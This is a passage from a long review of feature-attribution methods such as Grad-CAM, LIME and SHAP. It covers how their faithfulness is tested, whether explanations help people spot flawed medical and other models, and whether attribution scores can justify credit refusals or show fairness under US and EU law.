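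Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful explanation should keep some of its structure when only some of a model's layers are scrambled. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the output cannot depend on the grass, whatever happens in the layers above. When they scrambled only the upper layers of VGG-16, the grass and the surface of a lake remained irrelevant. In a ResNet, connections that skip layers carry much of the signal past a scrambled layer, so the scores for the 1,000 classes still correlate with the original ones. The explanation should therefore not change completely.

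One study compared the scrambling test with a deletion test that replaced image regions with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients in the deletion test but did worse than both in the scrambling test, so a user's choice between these methods would depend on which test they used.

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two fixes to these checks. One averages over repeated samples to reduce the effect of noise, and the other avoids measuring how similar two maps are. Both address measurement problems, but passing the revised checks still shows only that a method's maps depend on the model, not that they depend on it in the right way.

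### Tasks with a known answer

Whether an attribution method passes can also depend on the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit, so a trained and a random network may both respond to it. Similar maps for the two networks could then both be correct. To distinguish this from a failure of the method, they built tasks in which they knew where the correct maps should differ.

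In one task, the images contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to recognise the added shape, and both reached 99% accuracy. In another task, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the photograph from a certain group of classes determined the label. In the examples shown, guided backpropagation and plain gradients both highlighted the relevant object for the trained networks. The maps looked different for networks that had not learned the task, so guided backpropagation passed the test it had failed before.

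This design, often called planted ground truth, comes closest to a direct check of faithfulness. Ribeiro and colleagues used a simple form of it when they counted how many of the words a small model was known to use appeared in LIME's explanations. The main risk is that the model may not use the planted feature. A network that classifies shapes with 99% accuracy must be using the shapes. The network for paired photographs reached only about 77%, so it may sometimes have relied on the wrong photograph. A map that showed this would be faithful but look like an error. Planted features are also usually simpler and easier to separate than those in real data, so a method's success on them may not carry over.

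Researchers can also choose a standard of success after seeing the results. *AllotNet* (2026), which models people's moral judgements about distributing humanitarian aid, avoids this by fixing the thresholds before training. It uses an artificial population whose weights for seven criteria are known. To pass one of the checks, the model has to recover the three most important criteria exactly and reach a rank correlation of at least 0.85 over all seven. The check concerns the weights of a model designed to be readable, but the same precaution would work for SHAP or LIME scores.

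### Comparison with experts' outlines

In medical imaging, researchers often compare heatmaps with regions that radiologists have outlined. The hit rate, used in the pointing game, is the share of heatmaps whose brightest point falls inside the outline. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that the heatmap and the outline share, divided by the total area they cover together. If each covers 100 pixels and they share 80, the IoU is 80/120, or about 0.67.

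Some studies report high agreement. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* compared Grad-CAM with radiologists' outlines on 912 images and found an average IoU of 0.72 and a hit rate of 0.91. The few lesions it missed were mostly faint or smaller than 3 millimetres. *Diagnosis and detection of pneumonia using weak-label based on X-ray images* found an average IoU of 0.82 for CAM, but on only 20 chest X-rays. CheXlocalize, a larger chest X-ray benchmark, provides experts' outlines for ten kinds of finding. *MedicalPatchNet*, which proposes a network that scores each patch of an X-ray separately, used this benchmark to compare several heatmap methods with radiologists and found that the radiologists had substantially higher hit rates.

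Like the earlier tests of whether Grad-CAM finds objects, these figures are evidence about the model only if the model relies on what the experts outlined. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites a pneumonia model that relied on hospital-specific features of the X-rays instead of signs of the disease. A faithful heatmap for that model would highlight those features and score badly against the radiologists' outlines, while a method that highlighted the lungs in every image, whatever the model did, could score well.

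Low agreement with the experts can therefore come from a bad explanation or a bad model, and the comparison doesn't show which. It is more useful once other tests have shown that the heatmaps are faithful, because a mismatch then points to a fault in the model.

### A procedure for one model

By 2026, researchers had not agreed on which attribution method is the most faithful. Sarpong and Commey report that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions. Of the 105 works in their survey, 56 introduce a method and only 20 evaluate methods, with some overlap. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind a set of scores. The checklist makes results easier to compare but does not test them.

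A practitioner can learn more by checking a method on the model in question. Suppose a hospital suspects that its pneumonia classifier relies on a marker that one clinic prints in the corner of its X-rays:

1. State the question so that an experiment could answer it. "Does the marker raise the predicted probability of pneumonia?" is specific enough, while "Is the marker important?" is not.
2. Report the baseline and the units. Padmanabhan and colleagues describe a heart patient whose SHAP scores add up to −0.19 on the probability scale, which they also express as a risk about 36% below average. A reader who confused the two figures would nearly double the effect.
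3. Repeat the explanation with other random seeds, first on the same model and then on retrained copies. Grad-CAM involves no random sampling, so for a fixed network only the second check applies.
4. Plant a known feature. The hospital could stamp a small symbol on 90% of the pneumonia images and 10% of the others, and train a copy of the network on them. Erasing the symbol from test images shows whether the copy relies on it. If it does, the method should highlight the symbol in at least a share of images that the hospital has fixed in advance.
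5. Intervene on the original model. The hospital can cover the marker in real X-rays, paste it into X-rays from other clinics, and compare the changes in the output with those from covering or pasting a patch of the same size elsewhere. If the output changes only with the marker, the model uses it. If nothing changes, the model may still recognise the clinic from something else, such as the contrast of its images, so the hospital should also alter both together.

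## Do the explanations help people judge models and predictions?

Explanations can help people recognise a faulty model, mainly when the fault is easy to see and they have reason to suspect it. Controlled studies have found little evidence that explanations help people catch individual wrong predictions. An explanation can pass the tests in the previous section and still not help, because people have to notice something odd in it and work out what that means for the model.

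### The first tests with people: LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues recruited crowd workers who knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. They asked each worker which of the two newsgroup classifiers described earlier would do better in the real world, the original or the version trained without many of the misleading words. Each worker compared explanations of six messages, with at most six words per explanation. The researchers generated the explanations with LIME or a simpler word-removal procedure and chose the messages at random or by submodular pick, with 100 workers for each of the four combinations.

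All four groups did well, and LIME with submodular pick did best. Anyone who chose by accuracy on newsgroup messages would have picked the wrong classifier. But no group judged the classifiers without explanations, so the experiment doesn't show how much the explanations helped beyond reading the messages.

In a second experiment, workers improved the worse classifier by marking words to delete. Ten people each read ten explanations of ten words each, and the researchers retrained the classifier separately on each person's deletions, which produced ten classifiers. Five new people then marked words to delete from each of those, and a third round produced 250 classifiers. A round took 3.6 minutes on average. Accuracy rose on the separate set of web pages about religion, although the workers did not know it existed. This is stronger evidence than an opinion survey because the outcome was a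 better model. Words such as "Posting" plainly have nothing to do with religion, which helped the workers.

The best-known test used a deliberately bad classifier of wolves and huskies. The researchers trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to recognise snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. The classifier got two wrong, a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. After the students saw the same pictures with LIME explanations, the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25.

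The change is large, but no control group judged the classifier a second time without explanations. The students also never judged a good classifier, so the test can't show whether LIME made them distrust bad models or models in general. Before they saw any explanation, 12 of the 27 had already suspected that snow was a factor.

### The first tests with people: Grad-CAM and SHAP

Selvaraju and colleagues showed 43 crowd workers visualisations of photographs that contained two kinds of object, and asked which kind each visualisation depicted. The workers were right in 61.23% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone. Guessing would be right about half the time, so even the better result is modest. The test measures whether people can tell which kind of object a visualisation depicts, not whether the visualisation helps them judge a prediction.

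In another test, 54 workers compared maps from two networks, VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet, on images that both had classified correctly. They rated the networks' relative reliability on a scale from −2 to 2, where 2 meant that VGG-16 was clearly more reliable. The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. Both averages favor VGG-16, but scrambling a network's weights hardly changes guided backpropagation's maps. Some of the difference workers saw between the networks may therefore come from the networks' design rather than from what they had learned.

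Selvaraju and colleagues also found a fault that nobody had introduced on purpose. They trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses, using 250 images of each from a search engine. It did well on other images from the search engine but was right on only 82% of a separate test set. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network had labelled several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. The researchers then counted the training images and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. When they added male nurses and female doctors while keeping the total number of images the same, accuracy rose to 90%.

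Lundberg and Lee tested whether SHAP scores match the way people assign credit. Thirty people divided a patient's sickness score of 2 between two symptoms, fever and cough, after hearing that the score is 5 with only one symptom and 0 with neither. SHAP gives each symptom 1, because the first symptom to arrive adds 5, the second takes away 3, and SHAP averages over both orders. In a second story, 52 people divided 5 dollars among three men who had answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly. The group had earned one dollar for each correct answer by its best member. SHAP gives the men 3, 2 and 0 dollars. In both stories, the most common answers agreed with SHAP much better than with LIME or DeepLIFT.

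These people knew the whole rule, so they did not need an explanation. Their agreement shows that SHAP matches a common idea of fair credit, but not that it helps someone who doesn't know the model. A reader who sees that the cough gets +1 could still wrongly expect that curing it would lower the sickness score, when it would raise the score from 2 to 5.

In some of these studies, people looked for a fault that was planted or easy to recognise. The others measured something else, such as whether the explanations agreed with people's intuition. None tested whether people find a fault that is hard to see, or whether a convincing explanation makes them accept a bad model.

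### Data scientists who trusted the charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted income from census data. Five used SHAP, and six used a generalized additive model (GAM), a model whose effects people can plot directly. The researchers had built six common problems into the task. In one, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, so the predicted income jumped at 38. Only four participants questioned this jump, and only one noticed that the data listed federal employees under three different names.

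On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some used the charts to explain away the oddities. After a few checks, one participant concluded, "Test of means says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!" Several trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available. Another participant made the opposite mistake and largely gave up on SHAP after failing to understand how it calculated its values.

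A survey of 197 data scientists used the same data and models. About half saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model than the other participants did, so they did not ignore the charts entirely. But they were just as confident in the explanations, no more likely to voice suspicions, and about as willing to deploy the model. Across all groups, about two thirds rated the model as closer to ready for deployment than not. Participants also read the SHAP charts less accurately than the GAM charts.

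Every participant had one of the two tools, so neither study shows whether people would have judged better or worse without explanations. Kaur and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which showing people too much of a model's workings made them more likely to follow its mistakes, apparently because of information overload.

Experience seems to help somewhat. More experienced participants in the survey were less inclined to accept the nonsensical charts. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) observed and interviewed 23 data scientists. They found that novices used such tools out of curiosity, while experts were more cautious and concerned with efficiency. Showing several explanations together may also encourage caution. Three specialists who tried the side-by-side display by Kathirgamanathan and colleagues found it useful for avoiding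 over-trust, though this was their opinion and not a measured effect on their decisions.

### Shortcuts that nobody has named

A shortcut, or spurious signal, is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanations reveal shortcuts to people who don't know what to look for. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a model as flawed if adding the signal to other images made it choose that class more than 85% of the time.

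The researchers tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, but not LIME, SHAP or Grad-CAM. When an image contained the tag, the maps of a flawed model usually highlighted it, but this helps only someone who examines an image with the tag. The maps also often highlighted the tag for models that did not rely on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

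In a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, participants rated how likely they were to recommend a classifier of dog breeds for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some knew about possible shortcuts in advance, while others did not. The table gives the median ratings:

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
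|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective without a warning, and that when people were warned, only TCAV led them to reject the flawed model. TCAV measures how much a model depends on concepts that the user names, so a user who suspects that a model relies on stripes can test for that. The conclusion is fair if success means rejection, but the SmoothGrad maps lowered the flawed model's rating from 4 to 3 and left the sound model's at 4. The maps made people hesitate, which could be useful if they then test the model further.

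*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts effectively. It proposes a way to score all types of explanation on this task. A good score would mean that the explanations contain information about the shortcut, but a person would still have to notice it.

### Clinicians and biased models

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including X-rays and laboratory results, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They diagnosed two patients without AI and then six with AI predictions, three from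 an ordinary model and three from a biased one. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps over the X-rays.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how their accuracy changed from this baseline, in percentage points:

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the heatmaps made a difference of 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The experiment doesn't rule out some benefit, but even a 7.2-point improvement would leave more than a third of the harm. The extra 1.5 points with the ordinary model are also weak evidence for heatmaps, because the confidence intervals for the gains with and without them overlap widely.

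Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describe one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps revealed the bias by highlighting signs of age such as low bone density. The University of Michigan published an example in which the heatmap highlights the collarbones and vertebrae of a patient without pneumonia, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. To reject the prediction, a clinician had to recognise that bones are irrelevant to pneumonia and treat the heatmap as evidence against the model rather than as an imprecise explanation of a sound prediction.

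Other studies have found that most of the benefit comes from the prediction itself. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of 51 studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad maps. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. In another, 118 people who were not medical experts saw counterfactual images, LIME explanations or a third kind of map. The counterfactual images did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but trust and satisfaction are poor measures of success because a misleading explanation can increase both.

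### Do wrong predictions have strange-looking maps?

Hospitals often show heatmaps on the assumption that a doctor will notice when a model relies on the wrong part of an image. This works only if wrong predictions tend to have less plausible maps. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested that condition without human readers. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from one American hospital, then applied them to X-rays from that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each model made 303,768 decisions about whether an X-ray showed a particular finding.

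The plausibility score is the share of the heatmap inside the chest region divided by that region's share of the image. A score of 1 means that the map favours the chest no more than the rest of the image. For the convolutional network, the median score was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and wrong positive findings, and fewer than 3% of these findings scored below 1. A doctor who checked only whether the heatmap favoured the chest would therefore have accepted nearly all the wrong findings.

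When one correct and one wrong positive finding were picked at random, the correct one had the more plausible Grad-CAM map 48% of the time at the original hospital, no better than chance, and 62% of the time in Hanoi. The model's confidence was higher for the correct finding 65% of the time at the original hospital and 69% in Hanoi. An error detector that combined confidence with plausibility was never meaningfully better than one without plausibility. For the convolutional network, it was slightly worse in Hanoi, because plausible maps were associated with errors at the original hospital but with correct findings in Hanoi. LIME and SHAP maps showed a similar pattern on smaller samples.

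Both networks' Grad-CAM maps passed the scrambling test, so they did depend on what the models had learned, but they weren't useful as a warning. A radiologist might still notice finer errors that this measure doesn't capture, such as a map over the wrong part of a lung, but would face many false alarms because the maps' brightest points often miss the disease even when it is there. On 520 findings from Stanford, the brightest point of the convolutional network's map fell inside the experts' outline 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for points marked by radiologists. Chapagai and colleagues recommend monitoring such models by their confidence.

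Explanations may help readers more when they can check them against the image. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* reports that checkable explanations encouraged people to look for the evidence in chest X-rays. Participants judged whether fluid surrounded the lungs, with AI advice that was right in 18 cases and wrong in 6. Every participant saw the wrong advice on the same six X-rays, so the study can't fully separate the effect of wrong advice from that of difficult images.

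### When attributions did expose a shortcut

Attributions have nevertheless helped researchers find real shortcuts. Early in the pandemic, several teams trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) describes how DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps and networks that generate altered images to show that such models had learned shortcuts instead of signs of the disease. For most images, the models relied on regions outside the lungs. The data made such shortcuts easy to learn. The 2021 paper itself compared 655 X-rays of COVID-19 patients with 1,069 pre-pandemic X-rays of other pneumonia, and a model can separate two such groups by any difference between their sources.

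The models' reliance on header words in the newsgroup data and on nurses' hairstyles was also a real fault. Ribeiro and colleagues note that many researchers had published classifiers for the newsgroup data that would not work on other data, and that people in an earlier study had missed the problem even after looking at many mistakes.

In these cases the display could show the fault, because a list of words or a heatmap can highlight a header word, a face or the edge of an X-ray. A blurred background is much harder to see in a heatmap, and so is the type of scanner, which one hip-fracture model relied on, according to Adebayo and colleagues. The fault also has to look wrong to the reader. Almost anyone can see that "Posting" is irrelevant to atheism, but highlighted bones mean little to a clinician who doesn't connect them with age.

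How much an explanation helps also depends on the reader's task. The researchers who found these shortcuts were judging a model, so they could look for a pattern across many predictions. The clinicians had to diagnose one patient at a time, and a single odd heatmap is easy to dismiss. Researchers can also have reason to suspect a shortcut when a model does poorly on data from elsewhere. The doctor and nurse classifier had done worse on its separate test set, and another team had seen COVID-19 models do worse on private data than on the public data used to train them.

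The researchers also used checks besides the maps. Selvaraju and colleagues counted the men and women in their training images and retrained the network, Ribeiro and colleagues tested both newsgroup classifiers on new web pages, and DeGrave and colleagues used a second method. These checks are necessary because a map can highlight a tag that the model ignores. A hospital that trusted such a map could remove the tag and assume it had fixed the model, when the real shortcut was still there.

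Published successes don't show how often attributions reveal shortcuts, because nobody writes a case study about a shortcut that went unnoticed. Estimating that rate requires experiments that include models with known faults, sound models for comparison, and a group of participants who see no explanations. A group that sees scrambled explanations would also show whether people respond to the content or just to the presence of a chart. *Interpreting Interpretability* included such a group, and so did *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, which gave clinicians randomly shuffled scores in ten cases without telling them.

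## Can the scores serve as reasons for a decision or as proof of fairness?

Attribution scores can help a lender write a lawful refusal notice, but the law usually requires information that a list of scores does not contain. In fairness audits, a score of zero for race or sex is weak evidence of fairness, because a model can disadvantage a group without using the feature that defines it.

### Turning scores into reasons for a refusal

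In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to tell refused applicants why. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the responsible federal agency. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023), the reasons must be specific, be the principal ones, and accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. Saying that the applicant missed the qualifying score is not enough. The CFPB's official commentary adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

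The commentary does not require lenders to explain how a factor counted against someone, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. It also does not require them to offer recourse.

A lender that uses SHAP typically computes the applicant's scores, keeps the features that pushed towards refusal, groups related ones, and translates those with the largest scores into standard phrases. The commentary, which predates SHAP, describes two acceptable methods for scoring systems. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with an average and reports the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below it. One method uses the average for all applicants, and the other uses the average for those who only just passed. Other methods are acceptable if they produce substantially similar results.

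For a model that simply adds up points, these two methods amount to marginal SHAP with two different backgrounds, because each feature's SHAP score is its points minus the average points. Suppose such a model gives a refused applicant these scores, in points of risk:

| Feature | Background: all applicants | Background: applicants only just approved |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | +10 | +2 |
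| Card balances | +6 | +4 |
| Other loans | +5 | +1 |
| Recent credit applications | +3 | +7 |

With the first background, the main reason is the short credit history. With the second, it is the recent applications, because many people who barely qualify for a loan also have short histories. Both columns describe the model correctly, but the second is closer to a reason for the decision because it compares the applicant with people who were narrowly approved.

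The grouping of features and the number of reasons reported matter as much as the background. If the lender combines card balances and other loans into "level of debt", debt gets 11 points in the first column and moves ahead of credit history. If the lender reports only two ungrouped reasons from that column, it leaves out recent applications, which come first in the other column.

The commentary's methods have no obvious equivalent for models with interactions. SHAP can also fail the requirement that the notice include every principal reason. In an earlier section's example, a feature that guaranteed the output had a score of exactly zero. The top reason can also change when the lender retrains the model.

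Lenders can test for such failures by changing the reported features and running the model again. Blattner, Stark and Spiess used a similar test in a study of consumer lending with the American research organisation FinRegLab. Some of the tools they tested reliably identified features that drove refusals, even for complex models, but the tools varied in quality and none was best for every purpose.

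### What American regulators currently require

In a 2022 circular, the CFPB told lenders that a model's complexity did not excuse them from giving specific reasons. In a footnote, it warned that lenders using post hoc explanations must be able to validate their accuracy, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. The circular did not name SHAP or LIME. In a second circular, CFPB (2023) told lenders not to rely on the checklist in its sample forms if the listed reasons did not accurately reflect the decision.

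The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*), so lenders have lost its official guidance on complex models. They must still give accurate reasons, because that duty comes from the act and Regulation B. The withdrawals are not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court.

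PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a November 2026 warning from the Federal Reserve that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending. The article adds that a refused borrower's rights depend on how the lender obtained the rental history, which attribution scores do not show.

Colorado goes further than federal law. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, banks must disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data that the AI used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes. A list of the top four features would not meet this duty, because it leaves out other data that might contain a mistake. *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the state's rules also cover those two activities.

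### The European AI Act

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the deployer (the organisation that uses it) to interpret its output, and to supply instructions. A bank that buys a credit model could therefore expect documentation, but Article 13 doesn't give an applicant refused credit the right to an explanation.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed Article 13 of the AI Act to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. These include assessing creditworthiness, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Systems already on the market by then generally have to meet the obligations only if their design changes significantly afterwards, so a bank could keep using an old credit model without meeting them. Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*, is therefore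 wrong to say that Article 13 took effect in August 2026 and obliges systems to explain individual decisions on demand.

SHAP scores could form part of the documentation if the provider also states the baseline, the units and how much the scores vary. Caraker and colleagues argue that providers must disclose unstable rankings as a known and foreseeable circumstance under Article 13(3)(b)(ii). This reading is plausible, but the provision concerns circumstances that affect a system's accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and does not mention explanations. Technical standards do not yet settle the question. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one published harmonised standard, on quality management.

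Article 86 does give individuals the right to ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of a decision that significantly affects them, covering the system's role and the decision's main elements. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that this applies to decisions a person makes based on an AI system's output, as well as fully automated ones. Scores might identify some of the main elements, but they do not show whether a bank employee could overrule the model or what limit the bank applied to the predicted risk.

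It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The 2026 amendment did not postpone the chapter containing Article 86, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the act's general starting date. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify credit models as high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

### The ruling on automated credit checks

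Europeans already have a related right. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to fully automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). In that case, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check.

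The Court held that the company that ran the check must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must submit the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

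A table of SHAP scores avoids the problem of the complex formula, but a customer who reads "payment history: +0.4" still doesn't know the number's unit or what comparison it is based on. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different data would have led to a different result. Running the model on changed data shows this, but SHAP and LIME scores do not reliably do so, as the examples of recourse showed. A company that wants to rely on attributions would do better to use them to choose which changes to test, and then report the results.

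The British data-protection authority and the Alan Turing Institute describe LIME and SHAP in their guidance *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2020) as supplementary tools for models that people cannot interpret directly. The Financial Stability Institute, which advises financial supervisors, discussed both tools in a 2025 paper on explainability and listed inaccuracy and instability among their weaknesses. Neither document treats the tools' output as sufficient for compliance.

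### Why a zero score for sex proves little

Suppose a credit model does not have the applicant's sex as an input. It predicts a default risk of 0.05 for full-time workers and 0.15 for part-time workers, and the bank refuses everyone above 0.10. If 60% of the women and 20% of the men who apply work part-time, the bank refuses 60% of the women and 20% of the men. The marginal SHAP score for sex is zero for every applicant, which correctly shows that the model does not use sex. But part-time work acts as a proxy, a feature that carries information about group membership.

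Conditional scores, which respect correlations, do give sex a score. With equal numbers of men and women, two part-time applicants with the same predicted risk get these explanations:

| Applicant | Marginal: sex | Marginal: part-time work | Conditional: sex | Conditional: part-time work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0 | +0.06 | +0.01 | +0.05 |
| Man | 0 | +0.06 | −0.01 | +0.07 |

The conditional scores don't prove discrimination either. They show that sex is correlated with something the model uses, and they would be the same even if part-time work were a legitimate criterion. An auditor also needs the applicants' sex to compute them, but Regulation B generally forbids American lenders from asking for it outside mortgage lending.

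The table shows a problem with one proposed test of fairness. Popoola and Sheppard want explanations to be distributed the same way across groups for people who are alike in all relevant respects. They call a model procedurally biased if it reasons differently about different groups. These two applicants differ only in sex, and the model treats them identically. Yet it passes the test if the auditor computes the scores with the marginal value function and fails if the auditor uses the conditional one.

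Explanations can still reveal differences in treatment that don't show up in outcomes. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a test called the Equal Treatment Inspector. The auditor trains a second classifier to predict each person's protected characteristic from the SHAP scores alone. If it does better than chance, the auditor concludes that the model treats the groups differently.

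Suppose the bank's model also adds 0.10 to the risk of anyone with a car loan, which 20% of the women and 60% of the men have. If the two features are independent within each sex, predicted risks have the same distribution for women and men, and any risk limit refuses the same share of each. But women tend to have a high score for part-time work and men for car loans, so a classifier given the scores can predict an applicant's sex correctly 70% of the time.

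Whether this is unequal treatment depends on the definition. A man and a woman with the same job and loans still get the same prediction, and the inspector would give the same result for missed payments if one sex missed more of them. Ferrara addresses this with a separate method that tests whether a ranking is still related to group membership after accounting for legitimate features. No attribution method can determine which features are legitimate, so somebody still has to decide.

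Popoola and Sheppard conclude that post hoc methods can never certify that a model's reasoning is fair, because this requires causal assumptions that the data cannot supply. Their argument is convincing for proxies, where an auditor would need to know why part-time work and sex are related. But their conclusion is too broad, because an auditor can test whether a model uses the sex field by changing that field and running the model again. An audit that relies on explanations also has to allow for dishonesty, since a developer can build a discriminatory model whose explanations hide the discrimination.

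### Audits that depend on the training seed

Even an honest developer may get different audit results after retraining. Suppose an auditor suspects that a lender's model uses postcodes as a proxy for ethnicity and checks whether postcode is among its top features. If local house prices contain nearly the same information, retraining with a different random seed can swap the two in the ranking and change whether the lender passes.

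Caraker and colleagues call the conclusion of such an audit a coin flip, which is accurate only for features that are nearly interchangeable. The audit can also be right about both models, because they do use the postcode differently. But a model with a low score for the postcode may still disadvantage some people.

Comparing refusal rates between groups avoids this problem, because two models that make nearly the same predictions refuse nearly the same people. But such comparisons can mislead when a group is small, such as older women from one minority. Ferrara found that standard fairness measures often show violations in these groups that are only noise, and proposed statistical tests that account for group size. An auditor can use refusal rates to check whether a disparity exists, then use attributions to look for the features behind it.

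### The case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should rely on interpretable models, not on black boxes with explanations added (*Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions…*). An explanation that matched a black box on every input would be equivalent to it, so the black box would be unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must be wrong for some inputs, and the person affected by the decision cannot tell which.

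Rudin also disputes the claim that interpretable models are less accurate when the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or number of convictions. One example is a set of three rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It uses only age, sex and previous offences, yet is about as accurate as the commercial COMPAS score. One rule singles out men aged 18 to 20. A critic who thinks this is unfair can see the rule without an attribution method.

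Later evidence largely supports Rudin on accuracy for tabular data. Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of generalized additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Rudin's argument is harder to apply to images and long texts, where single pixels or words mean little. A model that experts call interpretable may also be no easier for its users to understand. In a 2022 study of public-policy applications, Bell and colleagues found that people did not consistently find interpretable models more explainable than black boxes.

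Interpretable models also have some of these problems. The part-time work rule is very simple, but it still refuses three times as many women as men. The points model in the refusal example is fully readable, but the lender still has to choose a comparison group before naming the main reason. Retraining can change which of two correlated features a simple model uses. However, an interpretable model removes any doubt about whether the explanation matches the model. This is a strong reason to prefer one for credit decisions, where the loss of accuracy appears small.

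### Attributions as one part of a review

Many organisations already run complex models that they have to document. Attributions give them an easy way to notice suspicious features, such as the message headers and the doctors' hairstyles. Pathak describes what can go wrong when an organisation has the tools but no procedure for checking their output. A financial company used a neural network to screen 50,000 transactions a day for fraud, with an accuracy of 98.46%. Although SHAP and LIME were both available, the team could not give an explanation that met the required standard when auditors asked why the system had refused a particular transaction.

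Pathak later estimated that 23% of the system's decisions lacked an adequate explanation, rising to 62% in the highest-risk category. The measure combines how much of the prediction the top features cover, how well SHAP and LIME agree, and how stable the explanations are over time. A company could track these figures to detect when its explanations are deteriorating. But none of the three components compares an explanation with the model's behaviour, and SHAP and LIME may disagree only because they measure different things.
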